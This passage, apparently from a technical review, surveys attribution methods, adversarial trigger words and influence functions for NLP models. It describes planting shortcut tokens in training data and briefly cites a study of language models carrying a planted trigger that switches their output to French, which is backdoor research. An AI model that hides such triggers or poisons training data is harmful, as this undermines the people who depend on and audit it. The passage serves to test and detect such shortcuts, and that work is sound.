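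They also deleted every word except "color" from all the questions, and the system kept more than half of its accuracy. This is less serious than it sounds, because the system kept 44.3% of its accuracy with no question at all, getting about 27% of the questions right. Mudrakarta and colleagues conclude that the system relies largely on the image. But a system that ignored both the question and the image could get some questions right by always answering "yes". Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, found that two other image systems depended more on the question than on the image.

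### Trigger words in the table system

The second system, Neural Programmer, turns a question into a program of four operations on a table. It correctly answered 33.5% of the validation questions in WikiTableQuestions, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia tables. Mudrakarta and colleagues scored each word in a question by its effect on the choice of each operation.

In the question "which nation earned the most gold medals", the word "gold" triggered the operation "first", which picks the top row. The answer was correct only because the table listed the nations in order of gold medals. Accuracy fell to 23% on altered tables that other researchers had made earlier. This discovery did not require attribution, since anyone who reads the program can see the operation "first".

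Attribution was more useful for finding trivial words that acted as triggers. In "what ethnicity is at the top?", the word "at" triggered the operation "next", and deleting it led to a wrong answer. Deleting a list of such words from all questions reduced accuracy from 33.5% to 28.5%. The same edit reduced the image system's accuracy from 61.1% to 52.0%. People often leave out these words when they type a search, so this failure could easily occur in practice.

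Mudrakarta and colleagues left one suspicion untested, that Neural Programmer had learned to skip a row of totals that not every medal table has. When given a medal table and no question, the system tended to choose an operation that excludes the last row, and column names such as "gold" and "nation" received high attribution scores for that choice. Renaming the columns would have shown whether the names were responsible.

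### Adding phrases that should change nothing

Accuracy fell most when Mudrakarta and colleagues put an irrelevant phrase in front of each question. They built some phrases from high-scoring words and others, as controls, from low-scoring words. The table shows percent accuracy.

| Phrase added | Type | Image system | Table system |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 61.1 | 33.5 |
| "in not a lot of words" | High-scoring | 35.5 | 20.6 |
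| "in not many words" | High-scoring | 32.5 | 15.6 |
| "what is the answer to" | High-scoring | 31.7 | |
| "if its all the same" | High-scoring | | 21.8 |
| "one way or another" | High-scoring | | 23.5 |
| "tell me" | Control | 51.3 | |
| "answer this" | Control | 55.7 | |
| "answer this for me" | Control | 49.8 | |
| "please answer" | Control | | 32.3 |
| "do you know" | Control | | 31.2 |

The controls make this the best evidence in the paper. Any unfamiliar phrase might confuse a system, and the control phrases did lower the image system's accuracy by 5 to 11 points. But "in not many words" lowered it by 29 points, while the equally long "answer this for me" lowered it by 11. The attribution scores had therefore correctly predicted which words would do more damage.

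The paper's headline figures are less representative because they combine several attacks, apparently counting a question as correct only if the system answers it correctly under every one. By this measure, accuracy fell to 19% for the image system and 3.3% for the table system. The 3.3% figure covers four attack phrases, while the control figure of 27.1% covers only two. With two of the attack phrases, accuracy was 5.6%, which is a fairer comparison and still far below the control.

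Control edits are just as necessary with newer models. *Surface Cues Over Structure* (2026) tests language models on descriptions of brain networks by altering the regions listed as hubs. Qwen3 changed its answer in up to 74% of cases and Qwen2.5 in at most 14%. Altering hubs linked to disease did not consistently disrupt answers more than altering random ones, so the changed answers are not evidence that the models used medical knowledge.

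### Misleading sentences in text passages

The third system found answers in passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) had shown that adding a misleading sentence to the passage often fools such systems. Mudrakarta and colleagues used word scores to explain why some of these sentences work and others fail. For the question "Who was Count of Melfi", adding "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Bracco" had no effect, but "Jeff Dean was the mayor of Melfi" changed the answer.

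Mudrakarta and colleagues suspected that an added sentence succeeds if it keeps the words that matter most to the system. In a set of 1,000 attacks, 37% of those whose added sentence lacked a high-scoring noun or adjective from the question succeeded, compared with 60% of the rest. This fits their hypothesis, but sentences that keep more of the question's words may be more misleading whichever words they keep. They also show five failed attacks that worked after they restored high-scoring words, but in three of these they also moved the sentence to the start of the passage, so the restored words may not be the reason. They give no accuracy figures for rewritten attacks on the whole dataset.

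### Finding the same edits without attribution

Researchers had already found much of this by behavioral testing alone. When Agrawal and colleagues showed three image question-answering systems only the first half of each question, the systems gave the same answer as they did to the full question in 40% to 49% of cases.

Goyal, Mohapatra and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Transparent AI Systems*, deleted words one at a time from questions put to a system that answers questions about images, and measured how much the probability of its answer changed. Words like "what" and "how" mattered most, followed by adjectives and nouns. Goyal and colleagues took this as a sign that the system focused on appropriate words, but Mudrakarta and colleagues treated heavy reliance on such words as a weakness. An edit such as swapping in "asymmetrical" can settle that disagreement, which a ranking of words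 can't, because the edit has a known effect on the correct answer.

Deletion also takes little compute for short questions. The question about the bricks has 12 words, so testing every single-word deletion takes 13 runs of the model, while integrated gradients takes at least 20 gradient calculations. Deletion would probably have exposed "symmetrical" too, though it can miss a cue that two words share, because either word is enough. Mudrakarta and colleagues did not compare the two methods. Their control phrases show that the attribution scores were informative, but deletion might have found the same trigger words.

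Automated search can produce test questions without attribution. In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) tested a BERT model whose training included unanswerable questions, so it could reply that there was no answer. Their program swapped words in a question until BERT gave the same answer with higher probability. For example, BERT correctly answered "San Mateo" when asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to, and gave the same answer with slightly higher probability when the question asked about Robert Oppenheimer instead.

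Swapping ordinary words worked on more than 60% of questions with a small search and on 95% with a larger one. But when Welbl and colleagues checked 100 successful edits by hand, only 51% were well-formed questions that needed a different response. Swapping names succeeded less often, but 84% of those edits were valid. In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) searched for rewording rules that keep a question's meaning but change the model's answer. Their rules caused four times as many mistakes as the bugs human experts found.

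### Questions reduced to a word or two

If low-scoring words don't matter, deleting them all should leave a sensible summary of what the model used. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* with input reduction, which deletes the lowest-scoring word, recalculates the scores, and repeats as long as the model's answer stays the same. The scores came from a simple gradient method that approximates the effect of deleting each word. The systems tested included the image system that Mudrakarta and colleagues had studied.

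| Task | Original | Reduced | Model's answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | "What color is the flower?" | "flower?" | Yellow | 83% → 82% |
| Passage | "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" | "did" | Colorado Springs experiments | 78% → 91% |
| SNLI | "Two man is dancing on the street" | "dancing" | Contradiction | 98% → 71% |

The reduced questions averaged 2.3 words, both for questions about images and for questions about passages. People could no longer answer most of them, and their accuracy on the image questions fell from 76% to 41%, although the model's answers stayed the same by design.

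The reduced question shows that "flower?" was enough to get the answer "yellow", but the image system may have used other words when it had the full question. "Yellow" is a fair guess at what someone might want to know about a yellow flower. The test that kept only "color" has the same limitation. Replacing a word is more informative than deleting it, because the new word can call for a different answer. One question asked where the Broncos practiced, and the passage named practice sites for both the Broncos and the Panthers. "Broncos" had the lowest score, and deleting it left the model about 90% confident in the right answer. Changing it to "Panthers" would show whether the model could use the name at all.

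A word's score also changes as other words are deleted. In a question about a company that "won free advertisement due to QuickBooks", "advertisement" was the most important word at first but became the least important after "QuickBooks" was deleted. Words with low scores can therefore still be important together, and a heatmap of word scores can't show how the words interact.

Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since nothing in ordinary training teaches a model to be uncertain about nonsense. When they trained the passage system to be less certain about reduced questions, the average length of those questions rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words, and ordinary accuracy did not suffer. In *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020) doubt that overconfidence or dataset artifacts are the main cause. Questions also shrank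 to between one and three words for BERT and XLNet, pre-trained models that should be better at judging their own uncertainty. The remaining words were partly useful to models trained on other datasets, which would be surprising if the words were artifacts of one dataset. An odd-looking set of important words therefore doesn't prove that a model is using a shortcut.

There is also a mathematical reason to follow attribution with edits. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that, like integrated gradients, satisfy completeness and a second property, linearity. They proved that such a method can give an input the same score in two sufficiently flexible models even if small changes to that input affect only one of them. This is a worst-case result, and trained models might behave better, but in experiments with tables and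 images, integrated gradients was usually close to random guessing at identifying which inputs affected the output. They did not test language models, for which other researchers have measured the method's accuracy by planting known shortcuts. Bilodeau and colleagues propose a behavioral test that changes the input many times and records what the model does.

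## Planted trigger words: scoring attribution methods against a known answer

Mudrakarta and colleagues could check a high-scoring word by editing it, but they couldn't tell how many cues integrated gradients had missed because they had no complete list of the words their systems relied on. Jasmijn Bastings and four colleagues at Google, including Filippova and Ebert, solved this problem by planting a cue in a text classifier's training data. They confirmed that the classifier relied on the cue, then counted how often each of four attribution methods ranked it first.

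Earlier comparisons had used substitutes for a known answer. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) scored methods partly by their agreement with words that people had highlighted, which rewards scores that look sensible, whether or not they are faithful. It also masked the highest-scoring words and measured how fast the model's performance fell, but masking gives the model texts full of gaps, unlike those it learned to classify. Filippova and Ebert note that studies with different substitutes recommended different methods.

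### How to plant a shortcut

The procedure starts with a guess about the type of shortcut a model might learn. Filippova and Ebert tried three types, all made from tokens that were new to the model. (A token is a word or piece of a word that a model treats as one unit.) The table uses "zeroa" and "onea", two made-up words from their example.

| Type | Rule | Tokens to find |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | "zeroa" means label 0, "onea" means label 1 | 1 |
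| Token in context | The same, but only if a third made-up token is also in the text | 2 |
| Ordered pair | Label 0 if "zeroa" comes before "onea", label 1 if it comes after | 2 |

They included the two-token types because real cues often consist of several words. For example, classifiers trained on film reviews learn to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10" and largely ignore the rest of the review. The "3" alone is not enough to tell whether the review is negative.

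For each type, the experiment has five steps:

1. Copy some texts from a real dataset, insert the tokens at random places, and set each label as the rule requires. "A charming and zeroa fun onea movie" gets label 0 (negative), although the review is positive. These texts make the dataset 20% larger.
2. For the two-token rules, insert one of the tokens alone into some ordinary texts and keep their labels. "A charming and zeroa fun movie" stays positive, which discourages the model from relying on one token.
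3. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data.
4. Test both models on new texts that all contain the shortcut.
5. Apply each attribution method to the first model's predictions and see where the planted tokens rank.

Filippova and Ebert used three datasets: SST2, which has film-review extracts of about 20 tokens; IMDB, which has film reviews about ten times as long; and a set of Wikipedia comments labeled toxic or not toxic. On each dataset, they trained BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text in sequence.

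Step 4 is a behavioral test that establishes the known answer for scoring the attribution methods. The labels in this test depend only on the planted tokens, so a model can't predict them from the rest of the text. Models trained on the original data scored 50%, while those trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7%. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by an average of 0.6 points or less, so the usual test would not have revealed the shortcut.

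The check can't confirm that a model learned the full token-in-context shortcut, because every text in the test contains the third token. A model that relied only on "zeroa" or "onea" would also score 100%. Step 2 discourages this, but texts without the third token would have tested it directly. If a model did ignore that token, an attribution method that correctly gave it a low score would be marked wrong.

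### Four methods and two measures

Models represent each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, and the gradient contains one number for each of these. Three of the four methods turn the gradient into a single score per word:

- The gradient norm measures the gradient's size and ignores its signs. The L1 norm adds up the absolute values, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squares. For a gradient of (3, −4), the L1 norm is 7 and the L2 norm is 5.
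- Gradient times input multiplies each number in the gradient by the matching number in the word's vector and adds the results. If the vector is (2, 1), the score is 3 × 2 − 4 × 1 = 2. This roughly estimates how much the output would change if zeros replaced the vector.
- Integrated gradients does much the same with an average of gradients on the way from a baseline to the real text.

The fourth method, LIME, needs only the model's inputs and outputs, not its gradients. It makes many copies of the text with random words hidden and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a simple formula that predicts the output by adding up a weight for each visible word, giving more influence to copies that are close to the original. Each word's weight is its score.

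The main measure of success is precision@k, where *k* is the number of planted tokens to find:

$$\mathrm{precision@}k = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(x) \cap \mathrm{planted}(x)|}{k}$$

$D$ is the set of test texts, $\mathrm{top}_k(x)$ is the set of the *k* highest-scoring tokens in text $x$, and $\mathrm{planted}(x)$ is the set of planted tokens in $x$. Suppose a method ranks the words of the "charming" example in the order "zeroa", "charming", "fun", "movie", "onea". Only one of the top two is a planted token, so the precision for this text is 0.5.

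The second measure, mean rank, is how far down the list a reader has to go to find all the planted tokens, averaged over the texts. In the example, the rank is 5, and a perfect method would get 2. Mean rank shows how far off a method is when it misses planted tokens. For an LSTM with an ordered pair planted in the Wikipedia comments, a plain average of the gradient had slightly higher precision than the L2 norm (0.60 versus 0.56), but a reader would need to go through 21 words on average with the plain average and 13 with the L2 norm.

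### Opposite results for BERT and the LSTM

The table shows precision averaged over the three datasets. Here, integrated gradients uses a baseline of zeros and LIME uses 3,000 copies of each text.

| Method | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, ordered | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
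| Integrated gradients | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

On BERT, the L2 norm scored 0.99 or higher in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. Its worst score was 0.87, for the token-in-context shortcut in the long IMDB reviews. Integrated gradients scored only 0.29 on the simplest task, the single-token shortcut in SST2, where BERT's answers depended on one made-up word in a text of about 20 tokens. The method failed to rank that word first in 71% of the texts.

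On the LSTM, the ranking of the methods largely reversed. Gradient times input and integrated gradients found the single token almost every time, while the L2 norm scored about 0.5 on the two-token shortcuts, as it would if it usually found one token and missed the other. A method that found a simple shortcut didn't always find a harder one. In the IMDB reviews, gradient times input had a precision of 1.00 for the single token but 0.35 for the token in context.

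The planted tokens may not always be the most important words. If the rule assigns the label "positive" to a review that is already positive, a word like "charming" may contribute to the answer too. Filippova and Ebert therefore repeated the test with texts whose planted label contradicts the original one, and got very similar results.

It isn't clear why the two networks differ. Filippova and Ebert suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its design lets information skip past individual layers, but they did not test this. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient, unlike integrated gradients, can always detect whether an output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in an input. This can't explain the reversal, because the proof covers LSTMs as well as BERT, and replacing a whole word is not a small change.

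### How much the settings matter

The name of a method doesn't fully specify what it calculates. The next table shows precision for BERT and a single planted token.

| Method | Setting | SST2 | IMDB | Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Gradient | Plain average | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Integrated gradients | Baseline of zeros | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
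| Integrated gradients | Baseline of mask tokens | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients | Baseline of padding tokens | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Integrated gradients | Mask tokens, explaining the probability | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| LIME | 100 copies | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 1,000 copies | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| LIME | 3,000 copies | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Averaging does badly because positive and negative numbers cancel. A word with the values (3, −4) gets an average of only −0.5, although the output is quite sensitive to that word. Atanasova and colleagues had already found that averaged scores for gradient times input were among the worst on their measures and that L2 versions did much better, so this result doesn't depend on planted tokens.

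The best baseline for integrated gradients depends on the dataset. A baseline of padding tokens, which normally fill unused space after a text, gave the best result on SST2 and the worst on IMDB. Precision can also depend on whether the method explains the probability of a label or the raw score from which the model calculates it. With mask tokens as the baseline, switching from the raw score to the probability lowered precision on the Wikipedia comments from 0.69 to 0.27. Using 1,000 points along the path instead of 100 made little difference.

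LIME's precision also depends on which token replaces hidden words. For the token-in-context shortcut in SST2, precision was 0.88 with the token for unknown words but 0.62 with the mask token. Filippova and Ebert suspect that this is because BERT saw the unknown-word token during fine-tuning but not the mask token.

Such choices can lead researchers to underrate attribution. In an experiment that Filippova and Ebert discuss, Pezeshkpour and colleagues planted single tokens in SST2, and attribution found them only 12% to 13% of the time. Filippova and Ebert blame the averaging, but it can explain only part of the low rate, because their own averaged scores reached 0.41 on the same dataset.

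### When nobody has the answer key

When an auditor examines an ordinary classifier, different attribution methods give conflicting lists of words, and there is no planted token to show which list is right. The auditor can't just choose the method with the best record, because the best method depends on the network, the length of the texts and the type of shortcut, and the auditor doesn't yet know the type.

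Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. In a separate study, the team showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favorite method, or didn't know how to decide.

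Krishna and colleagues measure agreement as the share of top-*k* features that two methods share. This is the same calculation as precision@k, with a second method's list in place of the planted tokens. The results on planted tokens show that it is unsafe to infer from high agreement that both methods are right. On BERT, gradient times input and integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros had the same precision in all nine combinations and nearly the same mean ranks. An auditor who compared only these two would probably see strong agreement, even on SST2, where both missed the single token 71% of the time.

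The two methods agree because they make similar assumptions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements to choices such as the baseline, the path from it to the input, and what it means to remove a feature. They argue that every method makes such assumptions and that researchers should report them with the scores. Reporting them would help readers understand why two lists differ, but it wouldn't show which list contains the shortcut.

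The protocol can partly solve this problem. An auditor can plant a shortcut of the suspected type in a copy of the model, find out which method and settings reveal it, and use those on the real model. Filippova and Ebert recommend the L2 norm for BERT classifiers on this basis. However, the auditor needs the training data and has to guess the type of shortcut, though not the particular word. If the auditor already suspects a word, it is simpler to insert it into some texts and see whether the labels change.

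If nobody suspects the word, someone has to notice it among thousands of lists. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) tests automating part of this work by grouping texts in which similar words have high scores. With the gradient L2 norm, one group contained all 227 texts with a planted shortcut and no others. Grouping by pointwise mutual information instead of attribution put 226 of them in one group, but they made up only 22% of it. The gradient result is encouraging, although the planted shortcut was again completely reliable.

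### Planted answers in large language models

The closest equivalent for large language models plants the answer in the prompt. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts in which most of the worked examples fit two rules and only one example shows which rule is correct. For instance, "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh", which could mean doubling the letters or adding two. Another example, where "vvv" becomes "vvvvv", shows that the rule is to add two. The model must then apply the rule to "i".

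Ye and colleagues fine-tuned six Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on five tasks of this kind and a simple recall task. They kept only the questions the model answered correctly and checked whether each attribution method ranked the decisive example in the top two of ten, which guessing would do 20% of the time.

Of the gradient-based methods, the plain gradient norm usually did best, as it did on BERT, and integrated gradients did worst on all six tasks. The gradient-based methods tended to do worse on larger models. Asking the model which example was most informative tended to work better on larger models, but it worked less well as the number of examples grew. On three of the tasks, no method did well.

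Erasing one example at a time and measuring the change in the output generally gave the best results, but it was far from perfect because it is hard to plant a known answer in a model that already favors one rule. In one task, the correct rule was either to choose the letter in a certain position or to choose the letter that differed from the rest. Without the decisive example, Gemma 2 2B almost always chose by position, so it was right 98% of the time when position was the correct rule and 0.5% of the time when it wasn't.

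Position was the correct rule in half of the questions. Erasing the decisive example barely affects the answer to those questions, so erasure has little to detect. If erasure always found the decisive example in the other half and did no better than guessing in this half, it would succeed 60% of the time overall. It actually succeeded 58% of the time. Many of its apparent failures may therefore be errors in the answer key, because the model didn't need the example.

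Other recent work on large models gives conflicting advice:

- *GrAInS* (2025) finds integrated gradients the most reliable of three gradient methods for choosing which tokens to use in steering a model's output.
- *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that integrated gradients performs poorly on large language models. Near the start of the path, the input is almost indistinguishable from a blank, so gradients there may have little to do with the real text.
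- *TracLLM* (2025) traces outputs to passages in long prompts and finds that adding up gradient norms, which worked relatively well for Ye and colleagues, gives noisy and inferior results.

These findings come from different tasks and measures of success, so they don't establish an overall ranking. Many comparisons still use deletion instead of a known answer. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) tests methods on six models and seven prompts by removing the top-ranked tokens and measuring how much the probability of the response drops. The paper notes that deletion can produce inputs unlike those the model normally receives. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adds that the results of such tests can depend on the scale of a method's scores and on how many tokens are scored.

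Researchers have also tested the other two kinds of attribution against known answers. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) fine-tunes language models on made-up facts, so that only the documents stating a fact can be its source, and finds that redundant and distracting text makes those documents harder to identify. For internal components, *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies models with a planted trigger that makes them respond in French. A component late in the network can rank high because it helps produce French words, even though altering it doesn't control the planted behavior.

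*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) runs a similar check on 116 internal features, but without a planted trigger. SHAP is a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the others. In the simplest setting, SHAP and integrated gradients gave the same result. Their scores correlated only moderately (0.26) with the size of the effect measured by altering each feature, and did not predict the effect's direction.

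### What planted tokens leave out

Natural cues predict the label less reliably than "zeroa" does. In MultiNLI, for example, many pairs with negation are not contradictions. Filippova and Ebert chose new tokens so that the rule would have no exceptions, and they note that this makes the tokens more important to the model. Existing words, such as actors' names, would also work if no text in the data broke the rule.

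A method that finds a perfectly reliable token may miss a cue that changes the output only slightly. The test may also be unfair to some methods. For example, gradient-times-input scores depend on the size of a word's vector, which may be unusual for a token that was absent from pre-training.

Natural cues also tend to occur together. If "nobody" and "sleeping" always appeared in the same hypotheses, one model might rely on the first word and an equally accurate model on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of overlapping features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Filippova and Ebert avoided this problem by making the planted tokens the only useful information in the test.

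Their results come from a single training run for each model. McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT behaved very differently from one another on HANS, so small differences between attribution methods could be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.99 and 0.29, which is large and consistent across datasets. The classifiers also had only two labels and, unlike NLI models, read a single text.

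No people took part in the experiment. Precision@k measures whether a token is near the top of a list. A reader would easily spot "zeroa" there but might miss a natural trigger such as "at", the word that misled the table system studied by Mudrakarta and colleagues.

Filippova and Ebert limit their claims to shortcuts that consist of particular words. They doubt that a person could recognize even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words, and they say the test would have to be repeated for shortcuts based on syntax or overlap. For example, a model might wrongly predict that "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor" because the sentences share their words. High scores for "doctor", "paid" and "actor" would be faithful, but a model that interpreted both sentences correctly could produce the same highlights. Filippova and Ebert cite Han and colleagues'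 suggestion that methods which rank training examples may reveal more than word scores for such cues.

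## Word overlap traced to training examples: influence functions on HANS

HANS gave good reason to suspect that BERT leans toward "entailment" when the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) looked for the same shortcut by tracing predictions to training examples. They reasoned that if overlap affects an answer, the training examples that most influenced the answer should have high overlap too.

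### Why word scores can't show overlap

Word overlap is a relation between two sentences, but feature attribution gives each word a single score. A high score can show that a word matters, but not that it matters because it occurs in both sentences.

HANS makes the problem worse because every hypothesis word also appears in the premise, leaving no unshared words for comparison. In an ordinary MultiNLI pair, some hypothesis words are missing from the premise, so if only the shared words had high scores, a reader might guess that overlap was the cue.

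### What an influence function estimates

An influence function estimates how a prediction would change if one training example had slightly more weight. Statisticians developed the technique decades ago, and Koh and Liang (2017) adapted it to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

Training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimize the average loss, where the loss $L$ measures how wrong the model is on one example. Suppose training example $z$ gets a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The loss on a test example then changes at the rate

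$$\frac{dL(z_{\text{test}})}{d\epsilon} = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

1. $\nabla_\theta L(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on the training example. With the minus sign, it gives the direction in which this example pulls the parameters.
2. $H$, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of the average loss, which measure how sharply the loss curves. Sharp curvature means that the other examples resist a change, so multiplying by the inverse $H^{-1}$ shrinks the pull in that direction.
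3. $\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}})$ converts the change in the parameters into a change in the test loss.

Removing one of $n$ examples is the same as setting $\epsilon$ to $-1/n$. For example, suppose a model's only parameter is the value it predicts for every input, and the training values are 1, 2 and 6. With a loss of half the squared error, the best parameter is the mean, 3. For the value 6, the gradient is 3 − 6 = −3 and the Hessian is 1, so extra weight raises the parameter at a rate of 3. The predicted effect of removing the 6 is −1/3 × 3 = −1, so the new parameter would be 2. The true value is the mean of 1 and 2, which is 1.5. The estimate is poor because removing a third of the data is a large change. With 10,000 examples, the predicted and true changes would differ by only 0.01%.

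Koh and Liang also tried the method on an error with a known cause. They took hospital data that included 24 young children and removed 20 who had not been readmitted. Of the four left, three had been readmitted, and a model trained on this data misclassified many other children. For one of these errors, the four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The model's coefficients were less revealing, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one for being a child.

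### Approximations for BERT

The hospital model was a logistic regression, whose loss has a single lowest point that training can reach. BERT's loss has many low points, and training usually stops before reaching one. Han and colleagues therefore had to make several compromises:

- The Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters, or 10<sup>16</sup> entries for a network with 100 million parameters. They never computed it in full. A method called LiSSA estimated the product of $H^{-1}$ and a gradient in 2,500 steps, using eight training examples at a time.
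- Where the loss curves downward, the formula can break down. They added a small constant to the Hessian, a fix known as damping.
- To save time, they used the smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned only the last four of its 12 layers, and trained on 10,000 MultiNLI pairs out of 393,000. Scoring those pairs for one test input still took about ten minutes.

They checked the estimates by removing a tenth of the training data and retraining with five random seeds. When they removed the examples with the most positive influence on an NLI prediction, the model's confidence in that prediction fell by 11.6% on average. Removing a random tenth changed it by 0.1%. The estimates therefore identify influential groups of 1,000 examples, but this check can't show whether the single top-ranked example is ranked correctly.

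### Influence plotted against overlap

Han and colleagues scored all 10,000 training pairs for each of 30 HANS pairs, chosen to cover every template. One HANS pair has the premise "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the hypothesis "The secretary encouraged the manager". The model correctly answered "entailment". One of the training pairs that most supported this answer has "Because you're having fun" as both premise and hypothesis. Another combines "Do it now, think 'bout it later" with "Don't think about it now, just do it". Both training pairs have high word overlap, though neither mentions managers or uses the passive voice.

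To measure this pattern, they plotted each training pair's overlap against its influence score. A pair can influence a prediction by supporting it or by opposing it, so if overlap matters, it should be high at both ends of the plot and lower in the middle. They fitted a quadratic curve,

$$\text{overlap} \approx a s^2 + b s + c$$

where $s$ is the influence score in standard deviations from the mean. A positive $a$ means that the curve is U-shaped, and an $a$ near zero means that overlap is no more common among influential pairs. The same method works for negation. The table gives the average value of $a$, multiplied by 1,000.

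| Test examples | Overlap | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| HANS, model answered "entailment" | 3.28 | |
| HANS, model answered "non-entailment" | 3.30 | |
| 50 ordinary MultiNLI pairs | 0.65 | |
| HANS, correct answer "entailment" | 3.05 | −1.13 |
| The same pairs with a negated hypothesis | 0.53 | 0.27 |

If overlap runs from 0 to 1, a value of 3.3 means that, ignoring the linear term, training pairs five standard deviations from the mean have about 8 percentage points more overlap than pairs at the mean. For the ordinary pairs, the difference is less than 2 points.

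Han and colleagues conclude that the model relied on overlap much less in ordinary examples than in HANS. That is plausible, and it means we can't infer from a HANS score how much a model relies on overlap in ordinary examples, where the premise rarely contains the entire hypothesis.

However, the coefficients could have a simpler explanation. Similar examples tend to have similar gradients, which gives them high influence on each other. HANS pairs overlap completely, so the training pairs that resemble them will have high overlap even if the model doesn't use overlap to choose its answer. Ordinary test pairs overlap less, so their closest matches in the training data will too.

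The first two rows of the table add to this doubt. Han and colleagues take the equal coefficients to mean that the model still recognized the overlap when it answered "non-entailment". But if the coefficient measured reliance on overlap, it should be lower when the model goes against the overlap rule. McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT would allow a better test, because some rejected most swaps of subject and object and others rejected none. If the coefficient were equally high for both kinds of copy, it would be measuring resemblance.

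The negation experiment has a similar weakness. Han and colleagues changed hypotheses such as "The lawyers saw the professor" to "The lawyers did not see the professor". The overlap coefficient fell and the negation coefficient rose, which they interpret as two cues competing. But the edit also adds "did", "not" and "see", none of which is in the premise, so the overlap drops from 100% to 57%. A hypothesis like "The lawyers did see the professor" would have been a useful control.

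Han and colleagues warn that finding a cue in the most influential examples is necessary but not sufficient to show that the model exploited it.

### Comparison with word scores

Han and colleagues also compared influence with gradient-times-input scores for individual words. They removed the word with the highest, lowest or middle score from each test input and recalculated which training examples were most influential. The table shows how many of the original ten most influential examples stayed in the top ten.

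| Word removed | Sentiment | NLI |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score (supports the prediction) | 65% | 46% |
| Middle score | 84% | 79% |
| Lowest score (opposes the prediction) | 76% | 33% |

Han and colleagues expected the supporting word to matter most. It did in sentiment analysis, but in NLI the opposing word mattered more. In a second comparison, training examples containing the top-scoring word had higher influence in sentiment analysis but lower influence in NLI. The researchers conclude that the two methods are consistent for sentiment analysis but not for NLI, and that influence functions may suit NLI better.

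The disagreement alone can't show which method is right. Poor word scores may be part of the reason for it, since gradient times input also did badly on BERT in the tests with planted words, where the task was simple classification. The scores were still somewhat informative for NLI, because removing a word with a score at either extreme changed the list far more than removing one from the middle. They seem to have been right about which words were important but wrong about whether those words supported the prediction.

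### Highlighting words inside training examples

Someone reading a list of influential training examples still has to work out what they have in common. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes this easier with a method that retrieves training examples and highlights the important words in them. In one version, a word's score is the gradient of the example's influence with respect to that word, so it measures how much a small change to the word would alter the influence.

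Highlighting words in retrieved training examples partly solves the problem with relational cues. The two sentences in a retrieved MultiNLI pair usually have some words they don't share, so a reader can see the overlap if the highlights fall only on the shared words.

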